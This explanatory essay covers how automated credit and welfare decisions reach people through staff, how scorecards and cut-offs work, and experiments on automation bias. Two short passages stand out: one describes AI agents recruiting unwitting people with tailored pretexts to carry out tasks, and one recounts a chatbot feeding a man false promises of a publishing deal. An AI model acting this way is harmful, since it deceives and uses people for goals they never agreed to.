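# How automated decisions reach people through human staff, and how AI systems use people who do not know it

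## Background: the person between the system and the decision

Banks, welfare offices and insurers use software to assess the people who apply to them, and many have an employee deliver the result. In a common case, a customer at a bank asks an adviser for a consumer loan. The adviser types in the customer's income and debts, and the software combines them with the bank's records and a score from a credit bureau. (A score is a number that a system computes to rank or estimate something about a person, here the chance that the customer will repay.) A red light appears on the adviser's screen, and the adviser tells the customer that the bank won't lend. When the customer asks why, the adviser doesn't know.

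The scene is an illustration, but its red light is based on a real display. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending in Germany, draws on interviews with 19 experts, ten of them employees of lenders. It describes a front-desk display in green, yellow and red, and reports that employees often do not understand the system behind it or their own part in the process.

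A refusal like this one involves four parties. The provider made the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority, here the bank. Both terms come from the European Union's AI Act, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find them useful outside the law as well. The intermediary, here the adviser, is a person who passes on, approves or carries out what an automated system has produced. The affected person, here the customer, is the one the decision is about.

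In practice, these roles overlap. At the German banks, a credit bureau supplies the score, but the bank's management sets the rules that turn it into a coloured light and its IT staff write those rules into the software, so the bank is partly the maker too. Decisions within an organisation are also divided among different people. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) distinguishes the practical decision-maker, such as a caseworker handling a single file, from the strategic decision-maker, who settles values and long-term goals. The caseworker may then face a conflict between the file and those goals that she has no means of resolving. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, complains that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates the system, and much less on whether the person affected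 has room to understand and question the outcome.

### What an intermediary may not know

An intermediary may not know that a machine produced the output. The clearest example comes from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which early accounts blamed on the pilots. According to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), investigators then found a design flaw in MCAS, an automated flight-control system, and found that Boeing had misled the American aviation regulator about it. The pilots' training materials therefore contained too little about MCAS. Boeing had also considered and rejected a warning light that would have alerted pilots to its presence. The parallel with a bank is loose, because pilots fly an aircraft and don't pass on messages. In an office, the equivalent would be a recommendation that software drafted and that reaches the clerk under a colleague's name.

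At a bank, an employee is more likely to know that there is a machine and not know how it arrives at a result. Some of the staff whom Züger and colleagues interviewed called their credit system "AI". Managers explained that it was nothing of the kind: it applied fixed rules and involved no machine learning. The mistake could matter a good deal. One adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension was due to start. The money would easily have covered the gap, but for the rating system he had no income, and the result would always be negative. Anyone who knows that the system looks for current income can see why its answer is worthless in this case, whereas someone who imagines an AI weighing the man's whole situation has some reason to believe it. (The adviser who told the story called the system an AI and spotted the blind spot anyway, so a wrong label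 doesn't always lead to a wrong judgment.)

An employee can also understand the machine tolerably well and still not know what its output is for, or how much of the decision it settles. For example, someone who marks an email as spam to keep their inbox clean can easily miss that the click also helps train the provider's filter (*Society-in-the-Loop*, 2017). A credit-risk expert assured Züger and colleagues that people make the decisions, since an analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating. That describes the analyst's job fairly, but it is less clearly true of the front desk, where a red light means that the adviser should reject the application. Advisers at these banks have some freedom to depart from the system, but those who have never tried may well not know how much.

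### A score has no plans for the employee

In the lending case, the software has no aim regarding the adviser. It computes a result from the customer's data, and the result would be the same if the bank replaced her with a colleague or a printed letter. If anyone uses the adviser, it is the bank, which pays her to explain, reassure and sometimes take complaints.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as email, web pages and payments. Some steps may require a signature, a bank account or physical work, and an agent can complete them by finding a person who has what it lacks, for instance by hiring someone for an errand. Choosing that person is then part of what the system does. It might adapt its message or pretext to the person, and it could try someone else if she refused. To do this, the system only needs to search among possible steps towards its goal,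 one of which is getting this person to act. It does not need intentions in any rich sense.

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. This distinction helps show where the person comes in in each of the two cases. A credit score is a prediction, which the bank's rules turn into a recommendation, and an employee comes in somewhere between recommendation and decision. A person recruited by an AI agent usually comes in at execution, after the system has settled what should happen.

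The complaint that a machine "uses" people covers two different situations. The adviser serves the purposes of an employer she chose and can question, and the issue is whether that employer gives her the information and authority her job requires. A person whom an AI agent recruits may serve a purpose she never agreed to, for a principal she doesn't know exists, and she may not know whom to ask about it.

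An AI system can influence a person without using them in this second sense. Ji retells the case of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time and showed them to a chatbot. Over some months, the chatbot went from praising the poems to offering a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and then named a place in his town where he should look for an agent and sign. He believed these false replies and went, but nobody came. Nothing in Ji's account suggests that sending him there served any goal.

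### What "human in the loop" means

Engineers and lawyers both speak of a "human in the loop", and they mean different people by it.

Model training does involve a loop. In active learning, which aims to make a model more accurate, the system picks the examples it is least certain about, a person labels them, and the labels change the model, which then picks new examples. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) notes that systems built this way typically treat people as labelling "oracles" or sources of expert knowledge, while the AI module controls the process. *Humanwashing* (2026) accepts that these are loops, but points out that nobody designed them to provide oversight, and that the decision systems now in service apply what a model learned earlier. An adviser who departs from a red light therefore doesn't necessarily change the lights that come later.

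The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so lawyers look for a person involved in the individual decision, such as whether to grant someone a loan or benefit. In this sense, a human in the loop is a person who must act before an automated output takes effect, or who can change it. An annotator who labelled the training data doesn't count. A software vendor could therefore advertise a human in the loop, truthfully in the engineer's sense, even if no one looks at any application.

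Even the legal sense covers two arrangements that Baum and Laux think should be kept apart. If a refusal goes out only once the adviser confirms it, she is what they call a gate, because no decision is made until she acts. If the software sends the refusal at six o'clock unless she objects, she is a switch, able to divert a process that otherwise runs without her. Baum and Laux reserve "in the loop" for the gate and call the switch "on the loop". When the adviser is busy or tired, cases pile up behind a gate but go through with a switch. With a switch, automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of one, against other evidence at hand) therefore favours the system's decision by default. But a gate does not prove that anyone scrutinised the case, since on their definition a sign-off remains a gate however routine it has become.

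Crootof and colleagues define the human in the loop even more broadly, as anyone involved in a particular decision that an algorithm helps to make, including someone who only rubber-stamps it. They chose this definition deliberately, because laws often put a person into a process without making sure that the person can achieve anything there. They also call it misleading, since whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. A lift has no human in the loop if its task is to move between floors, because there is no longer a lift operator, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop. Züger and colleagues observe something similar in lending, where the entries of customers who apply online become so important to the outcome that the customers themselves take on a human-in-the-loop role, without an adviser to tell them what to put in which field.

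### Nine things the person might be there for

American and European rules increasingly require a human somewhere in the process. The researcher Ben Green, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, collected more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Such rules rarely state the person's purpose. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine possible roles, and one employee may fill several at once.

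A person in a resilience role takes over, or stops everything, when the system breaks down. Someone in a justificatory role gives reasons that people can accept, and someone in a dignitary role spares them the indignity of being judged by a machine alone. A person in a friction role slows a process that would otherwise run too fast, and a "warm body" is there because someone wants to preserve the job.

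The role most people have in mind for the human is correcting errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them seldom checked. When people didn't answer, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no employee involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of these automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those an employee had reviewed. The difference is large, but the reviewed cases may not have resembled the others, and a reviewer who approves that many false accusations is a weak safeguard. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud finding. Crootof and colleagues also count countering bias as correction, along with adjusting a sensible general rule to fit an unusual case, such as that of the man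 with the severance pay.

Another person is there to take responsibility. A doctor who receives a suggestion from diagnostic software, and has the time and knowledge to reject it, should answer for the treatment. But US regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact, leaving the driver formally in charge with no time to act. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against scapegoating people when an arrangement fails for reasons outside their control.

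A person in an interface role stands between the software and the public. The bank adviser does this when she turns a customer's untidy finances into entries that fit the form, and when she puts a red light into words for the customer. Crootof and colleagues treat the role as a borderline case, since someone who only types in data and reads out results may only appear to be in the loop. Their example is a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who answers every complaint with "that's all the computer will let me do".

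Finally, there is the stand-in, who is present only so that the organisation can point to a human being, such as an employee who confirms each refusal without opening the file. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop today are stand-ins, but they give no count. Züger and colleagues think the GDPR has encouraged the practice, because its rule against purely automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add someone as a formality.

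These roles make different demands. To correct an error, a person must be able to change the result. To justify a decision honestly, she needs insight into how the system reached it, but she doesn't need the power to change it. To take the blame, she only has to be there. An adviser who sees only a red light can serve as interface, stand-in and someone to blame, but she can correct only the errors the customer happens to tell her about. She may not know which of these roles she holds. Züger and colleagues find both the legal requirements and employers' instructions so imprecise that they doubt people can fulfil the roles in practice.

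## How a credit score becomes a bank employee's answer

A loan application passes through a form, a rating, a credit agency's score and a cut-off before a red light appears on the adviser's screen, and each step discards some information about the applicant. In a hypothetical example, a woman on parental leave asks her bank for a consumer loan. Her employer has confirmed in writing that she will return to her old job, at her old salary, in four months.

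### From the form to the points

The form asks for monthly income, so she enters her parental allowance, which is what she currently receives. There is no field for the employer's letter. The first information is therefore lost before any calculation, and the software will treat a temporary drop in income as her normal income. *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a German-language report on the same interviews as *Crediting Humans*, notes that unusual cases often depend on future events, such as a job with a fixed starting date or a payment still to come. One bank employee told the researchers that online forms often have no free-text field, so the customer has nowhere to explain.

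The bank then turns the entries into a rating of its own. Many lenders do this with a scorecard, a table that assigns points to each answer. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) prints part of a sample card. An applicant who has never been 30 to 59 days late with a payment gets 8 points, one who has been late once loses 13, and one who has been late more often loses 29. An applicant with a monthly income of up to 3,000 loses 4 points, one with an income above 10,000 gets 5, and one who leaves the field blank gets 2. On this card, a woman with a small parental allowance would score 6 points higher by leaving out her income than by stating it truthfully.

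The points come from records of earlier loans. The developer divides each characteristic into bands and compares the borrowers who repaid with those who defaulted. Suppose the lowest income band contains 10 percent of the repayers and 20 percent of the defaulters. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) defines the band's weight of evidence as the natural logarithm of the first share divided by the second, here ln(0.10/0.20), or about −0.69. A negative value means that defaulters are over-represented in the band. The developer then fits a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. It adjusts the weights so that related signs of trouble, such as low income and late payments, don't count twice. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out that anyone can work out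 the resulting sum by hand.

Banding also removes differences within a band, so on the sample card an income of 3,100 earns the same points as one of 5,000. Once the points are added up, nobody can tell from a low total alone whether it comes from missed payments or a low income.

The bank also buys a score from a credit agency, in Germany usually SCHUFA, which computes it from data such as past defaults, credit cards and current loans. Banks and other companies, such as mobile phone providers, report much of this data. SCHUFA says it checks the data extensively, but a lawyer whom Züger's team interviewed had found certain suppliers unreliable, and said that people who challenged those suppliers' entries almost always got them deleted. He had never heard of SCHUFA taking a supplier's reliability into account when computing a score. The bank receives a number that doesn't show whether any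 entry behind it is disputed. Banks rely on this number so heavily that the EU's Court of Justice has had to rule on when the decision still counts as their own.

### The formula and the cut-off

To be of use, the points have to correspond to a risk. Lenders usually put them on a scale with this formula:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repayment)

The odds are the number of borrowers who will probably repay for each one who will probably default. A lender sets the scale by choosing the odds at one reference score and the number of points that double them. The documentation of toad, a software package for building scorecards, follows a textbook in which 600 points mean odds of 50 to 1 and every 20 points double the odds. The factor is then 20/ln 2, or about 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50, or about 487. Because the score uses the logarithm of the odds, adding points multiplies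 the odds. The low-income band in the example above halves the odds, so on this scale it lowers the score by 20 points, provided the regression leaves its weight unchanged.

A score of 600 may mean something different at another lender. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (Sinay, Jiang and Jennings, 2025) uses a bureau score on which 650 meant odds of about 4.7 to 1. On the textbook scale, 650 would mean about 283 to 1. An employee who sees a score but doesn't know its scale learns very little from it.

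Suppose the invented bank uses the textbook scale, and the woman on parental leave scores 572. Then ln(odds) is (572 − 487.1)/28.85, or about 2.94, which gives odds of about 19 to 1 and a default risk of about 5 percent. Lenders usually base their decisions on this estimated default risk, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023).

Whether 5 percent is too much depends on how much the bank earns from a good loan and loses on a bad one. If it earns €400 and loses €10,000, it needs 25 good loans to make up for each bad one. The bank therefore breaks even at odds of 25 to 1, which corresponds to a score of 580 points. It shows a green light from 600 points, yellow from 580 and red below that.

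| Score | Odds of repayment | Default risk | Average result per loan | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 0.8 to 1 | 56% | −€5,440 | red |
| 572 | 19 to 1 | 5.0% | −€121 | red |
| 579 | 24 to 1 | 4.0% | −€14 | red |
| 580 | 25 to 1 | 3.8% | €0 | yellow |
| 600 | 50 to 1 | 2.0% | €196 | green |
| 602 | 54 to 1 | 1.8% | €209 | green |

The bank estimates that 19 out of 20 applicants with her score would repay. It turns her down because it would lose more on the one who doesn't than it would earn on the other 19. The cut-off is therefore a commercial choice. If the bank charged more and earned €600 on each good loan, break-even would fall to about 17 to 1, or 568 points, and she would get a yellow light with the same score.

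A cut-off also hides some of the bank's mistakes. Züger's team note in their German report that a bank can check for defaults only among the loans it has granted. If it turns away everyone who scores below 580, it never finds out how many of them would have repaid.

### What the adviser sees, and what she says

The red light also doesn't show how far a score is from the cut-off. At 579 points the bank would lose about €14 on an average loan, and at 480 more than half the applicants would default, yet both scores produce the same red light. In the German banks, advisers can in principle look up the score and other data, but the system shows these only on request, and according to the interviewees advisers rarely ask.

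An adviser who doesn't look has only a colour to put into words. She may say that the customer's creditworthiness isn't sufficient, or simply that the bank can't offer the loan. The customer is likely to conclude that the bank doubts she will pay, though it has put the chance at 95 percent. Neither of them learns that the obstacle is the income field. On the invented scorecard, her usual salary would add 30 points and bring her to 602, which is green. (On Poretschkin's sample card the whole range of incomes is worth only 9 points, so the invented bank attaches unusual weight to income, unless the two cards use very different scales.)

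An adviser who knew about the 30 points would still have to consider whether the woman has savings, which a person can ask her about. Until she returns to work, she has to pay the instalments out of her allowance, so 602 may be a fair estimate of her risk if she has savings but is too generous if she has none.

### Yellow lights and the manual route

In the traffic light study, Züger and colleagues examined loans of up to about one million euros. They held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, and research and consumer organisations, then conducted 13 interviews with 19 people, and used the material to model the lending process.

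When the system reaches no clear recommendation, it shows yellow, and the adviser passes the case to a risk analyst. The adviser may add a recommendation, which doesn't bind the analyst. The analyst receives the automated rating with everything else the bank knows about the customer, and may disregard the rating in either direction. Interviewees said that analysts usually make one or two decisions a day, which leaves time to examine each case thoroughly. That pace probably applies only to larger loans, because a yellow case at the invented bank brings in less than €200 on average, which wouldn't pay for half a day of an analyst's work. A small yellow case may well get a much quicker review.

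Züger and colleagues regard this kind of escalation as good practice and recommend it for other fields. They would also widen the resilience role, which Crootof and colleagues reserve for breakdowns, to include cases that a system hands over because of uncertainty. The weak point is the definition of uncertainty. At the invented bank, a case goes to an analyst when its score falls within a certain range, and the woman on parental leave misses that range by eight points. Her application has a valid entry in every field, so the calculation registers no uncertainty. But one of those entries will be out of date in four months, and the score does not reflect that.

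An adviser at the German banks who sees that such a case doesn't fit can start a manual process instead of relying on the automated assessment. One interviewee had done this for parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. He had thought the bank would never finance it, but a colleague who processed applications found the circumstances understandable and told him to do everything by hand. In the same set of interviews, the adviser to the man with the severance pay also expected a person to overrule the rating.

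The banks deliberately allow their staff to depart from the recommendation, so Züger and colleagues distinguish this discretion from the tricks employees elsewhere use to get around their software. They propose a further role for such discretion, "special case handling", and conclude that human expertise and control still play quite an extensive part in consumer lending. Several interviewees valued experienced judgment above the system's output, while others considered the automated recommendation more objective.

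Discretion can also hurt an applicant. The adviser who told the severance story complained that the credit department sometimes turned down a sound business customer because an earlier borrower from the same industry had defaulted. A financial researcher heard a bank representative say at a conference that the bank would refuse even a consumer loan if the employee had a bad gut feeling, however good the figures looked.

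By contrast, the German report finds that the adviser at the counter has practically no room to decide when the light is clearly red or green. Someone more senior reviews a red case only if the adviser identifies it as an exception or the customer expressly asks. The two accounts are compatible if most of the discretion lies with the analysts and in the manual route. The chances of the woman on parental leave therefore depend on her conversation with the adviser. She has to mention the letter, or the adviser has to ask why her income is so low, and one of them has to know that a manual route exists.

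It helps if the adviser understands what the system can and can't take into account, but some employees didn't. The adviser who called his bank's system an AI admitted he wasn't sure it was one. When asked how automated decisions are made, others spoke of "experience" or "gut feeling", and even people directly involved in lending sometimes credited the software with abilities it didn't have.

It is unclear how far these findings apply elsewhere. The researchers interviewed only 19 people, all in Germany, including four from the same bank and four from SCHUFA. They warn that practices at other lenders may differ. They relied on what people said about their work and did not measure how often advisers start a manual process or how often it succeeds. Bank employees also have some reason to describe their own judgment as indispensable.

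A more serious weakness is visible only when the two publications are compared. The German report's list of interviewees includes only one customer adviser, and he serves business customers. He is the source of the stories about parental leave, severance pay and the unlucky industry, as well as the complaint about free-text fields and the doubt about whether the system was AI. *Crediting Humans* attributes some of these remarks to an "internal banking expert" and others to a "business customer advisor", so a reader could easily think they came from several people. His remarks show that a manual route exists at one large bank, but they are weak evidence of what usually happens when a private customer gets a red light.

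### How far machine learning has replaced the scorecard

By 2026 lenders were using both scorecards and machine learning, but reliable percentages for either are hard to find. According to Sinay and colleagues, financial technology firms and larger institutions both use machine learning for their in-house credit models. But the larger institutions often still build scorecards with licensed software, and use machine learning to help choose the variables or set the bands. Poretschkin likewise describes logistic regression with partly automated banding as a common way to score applicants.

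European supervisors give the impression that banks have gone further with AI in credit scoring than the German study suggests. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) lists credit scoring among the uses of AI in banking. At workshops held by ECB Banking Supervision, which oversees the euro area's largest banks, banks said they used well-established machine learning techniques for scoring. None reported using generative AI for it, citing development time, cost and trustworthiness. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary of the German study by the institute that carried it out, calls adaptive AI "not yet widely used" in creditworthiness checks.

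Part of this disagreement may be about words. Poretschkin ranks systems by how much of their logic comes from data. Rules written entirely by people are at level 0. Logistic regression is at level 1, because people choose the form of the equation and only its numbers come from the data. Decision trees are at level 3, because the data also determine which tests the model applies and in what order. It is unsettled whether a level 1 system counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. An earlier draft of the Act listed logistic regression as a machine learning technique, but the European Commission's guidelines seem to exempt it, in a passage that Poretschkin finds confusing. A bank that reports "well-established machine learning" could therefore mean something close to a traditional scorecard. The adviser who wasn't sure whether his system was AI probably had better grounds for doubt than he knew, although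 fixed rules like those the managers described would fall outside the Act's definition.

If a bank does replace its scorecard, the employee may not notice. Sinay and colleagues trained a model that combines many decision trees and produces a value between zero and one. Credit departments usually want such values converted to the familiar range and rounded to whole numbers, so that existing policies continue to work. This conversion introduces errors. With the usual straight-line method, applicants at 650 points had actual odds of 6.6 to 1, compared with 4.7 to 1 on the scale, so they were safer than their score implied. A curved conversion brought the actual odds to 4.3 to 1. It also produced 347 distinct scores instead of 227, so the straight-line method had given many applicants the same score although their model values differed. With either method, an adviser would see a three-digit number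 or a coloured light.

The larger change is that, in a model built from many decision trees, the effect of one fact about the applicant depends on the others. On a scorecard, a salary band has a fixed number of points. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which applicants with otherwise similar records have a default risk of 10 percent, and information about one applicant's revolving credit (such as credit card balances) raises that applicant's risk to 20 percent. The odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, which would lower the score by about 23 points on the invented bank's scale. For someone with a different record, the same balances could lower it by more or less. There is no longer a table showing the points for a low income, and reason codes, the short phrases that name what lowered a score, become harder to derive. *Interpretable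 hybrid credit scoring* proposes a compromise that keeps the scorecard and adds a machine learning correction.

According to *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), complex models are more accurate but harder for people to check. When a bank cannot see how a score was produced, it is harder for the bank to recognize an error and to correct or override the score. An explanation of the individual score can help an employee judge whether to follow it.

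This loss affects the analyst more than the adviser, because an adviser who sees only a colour never had the points. An analyst with a scorecard can see that the parental allowance took 30 points off the applicant's score and can add them back on paper. With the newer kind of model, she would have to enter the usual salary, run the calculation again and compare the results, and what she learned about salaries from this case might not hold for the next one.

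## Why employees follow the system's output

Whether an analyst reruns the model for the woman on parental leave depends on how the analyst treats the first result. Psychologists have studied this question as "automation bias" since the 1990s, mostly in cockpits and hospitals.

The term "automation bias" applies only to someone who has other evidence and follows the system anyway. An adviser shows no such bias if the system's red light is all she has to go on, or if her employer forbids her to depart from it. The customer cannot tell which of these situations the adviser is in.

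### Two kinds of error

People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, as when the adviser has the employer's letter in front of her but turns the woman down because the light is red. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a customer with a green light mentions that his factory will close in the spring, and the adviser prints the contract without asking about the closure, although she would have asked if the light had been yellow.

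People also overlook things without a computer, so *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared how people performed a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button. There were about a hundred such events over eight short flights. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

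Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). The aid must have caused most of the misses, since nothing else differed between the groups. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 percent), and almost a quarter of them followed all six. The results for wrong instructions have no comparison group because students without the aid received no instructions.

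Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 occasions when the aid was right and about six fewer on the other twelve. A manager who looked only at the total would reasonably call the aid a success.

The students estimated that the aid gave correct instructions about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who said that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. In an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka attributed much of the effect to a liking for shortcuts. The article also compares the computer to a team member, since people often make less effort when they share a task, and to an authority whom they hesitate to contradict. It adds that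 a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the computer.

Experienced pilots made the same mistake as students in a psychology experiment, who have little at stake. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

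### A stricter measure

The 65 percent doesn't show how the students would have judged each situation by themselves. A stricter measure records people's answers before they see the advice, then calculates how often they switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when the advice is wrong. Suppose an analyst working alone correctly decides 40 applications that the software gets wrong. If she changes 10 of those decisions to the wrong answer after seeing the software's output, her rate is 25 percent.

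In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, because one common genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells.

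In 67 of the 560 aided assessments, an expert crossed that threshold to side with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Yet the AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. When the experts had no time limit, for instance, their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7 percent, which is the 38 changes from a right answer to a wrong one divided by all 560 assessments. In some of those assessments, the AI's advice could not have caused such a change, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong alone. The rate would be higher if these were excluded. If 150 assessments remained (an invented figure), it would be 25 percent. However, the AI may not have caused all 38 changes. An expert who answers 27 percent one day could well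 answer 24 percent a fortnight later without any advice, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided.

For half the images, the experts had only ten seconds. They made the same number of these errors with the countdown as without it, 19 in 280 assessments each, but the errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4. Their reliance on the AI's figure, on a scale from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted outright), also rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Nineteen cases are not many, and Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually face a pile of specimens rather than a countdown. The result is also hard to apply to a welfare office, where a caseworker who can only approve or refuse cannot make a larger error.

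More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Relying on it less helps when the AI is wrong, but it also makes people slower to accept a correction.

### Why a reliable system is harder to check

Suppose the software at the bank reaches the right decision in 95 of 100 cases and the analyst, working alone, in 80, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The software is right and the analyst wrong in 19 cases (0.95 × 0.20), and the analyst is right and the software wrong in 4 (0.05 × 0.80). When they disagree, the software is right about five times out of six. An analyst who always follows the software will get 95 decisions right, 15 more than she would alone, but she will also pass on the four errors she could have caught. If the software improves to 99 percent, it is right in 96 percent of their disagreements, and she has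 even less reason to trust her own objections.

To do better than the software, she must recognise which of the 23 disagreements are the four. She can do that if she has information the software lacks, such as the employer's letter, but a general feeling that something is wrong won't help her much.

As the system improves, each error also takes longer to find, so most people would start checking less. If a thorough check takes ten minutes and one recommendation in 20 is wrong, an employee spends a little over three hours for each error she finds. If one in 100 is wrong, she spends almost 17 hours, or two working days, and the other 99 checks only confirm the recommendation.

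The experimental evidence fits this reasoning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people make significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, or about nine more correct readings per hundred scans. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, fewer than two per hundred scans, to automation bias. A hospital would accept that trade-off, though the patients whose scans were misread because of automation bias might have been better off with a clinician who hadn't seen the AI's answer.

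### When people reject the advice, or pick what suits them

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject an automated output even when it is more accurate than their own judgment. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

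Their own experiment tested for both tendencies. In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, decided whether aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or hostile. After each first answer, most saw a recommendation, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from a nine-country survey that had used the same test in 2022. In the easier rounds, where each picture showed enough detail to check the advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of trials, and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both figures include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 18.2 and 8.3 percent, as estimated with a statistical model.

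The tendency varies between groups, and the cadets were also better at choosing when to defer. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the advice came from a source with extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when the source was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two, switching in 11.7 and 11.4 percent of cases. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. Another possible reason is that the public did badly at the task and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds the public got 52 percent right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 percent. However, the gap between the groups remains when the statistical model controls for practice scores.

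Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to count people as rejecting the advice when they were right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, roughly the number expected if all their easier rounds with AI advice were included, whether or not the AI disagreed with them. Rosbach and colleagues provide better evidence of reluctance. They found that the pathologists hesitated to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimate, whether the AI was right or wrong.

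Neither tendency explains why some people follow or ignore advice depending on whom it concerns. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. The researchers found no automation bias. In the second, they varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The published version (2023) adds a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, in which the pattern didn't appear, so the evidence that officials behave this way comes mainly from participants who weren't officials. The civil servants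 took part shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that it had made them more careful.

The difference in tasks helps reconcile the absence of automation bias with the flight simulator results. The students in the simulator had to watch a screen and steer at the same time, so they could overlook a gauge. Someone who reads a prediction alongside the contrary evidence has already done most of the checking. An adviser with a letter on her desk and a red light on her screen is closer to the second situation, if she has time to read the letter.

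*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that police officers also trusted and followed AI recommendations when these matched their intuitive professional judgment. This offers some protection when the AI is wrong and the officer's instinct is sound. But a prejudiced officer will reject advice that contradicts his prejudice and cite advice that supports it.

### Caseload, targets and blame

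The participants in these experiments had no supervisor and no queue of people waiting for them. *Summary of “AI Safety and Automation Bias”*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses causes of automation bias in the organisation and the technical design as well as in the user. Kahn and colleagues go further and argue that if an organisation's procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, whoever wrote the procedures is responsible for the resulting errors.

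In a hypothetical benefits office, each caseworker has eight hours to handle 24 cases, or 20 minutes per case. She can confirm the system's recommendation with a click. To depart from it, she has to write a justification and get a supervisor's signature, which takes half an hour. If she does this four times a day, she spends two hours on paperwork and has only 15 minutes left for each case. The rule stops staff from turning people down over a grudge or a gut feeling, but it doesn't require her to justify agreeing with the system, even when agreeing is a mistake.

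A target can have the same effect without any rule about individual cases. If the office expects staff to match the recommendation 95 percent of the time, a caseworker who has reached her limit for the month by the 20th will hesitate to override another recommendation, however strong her reasons.

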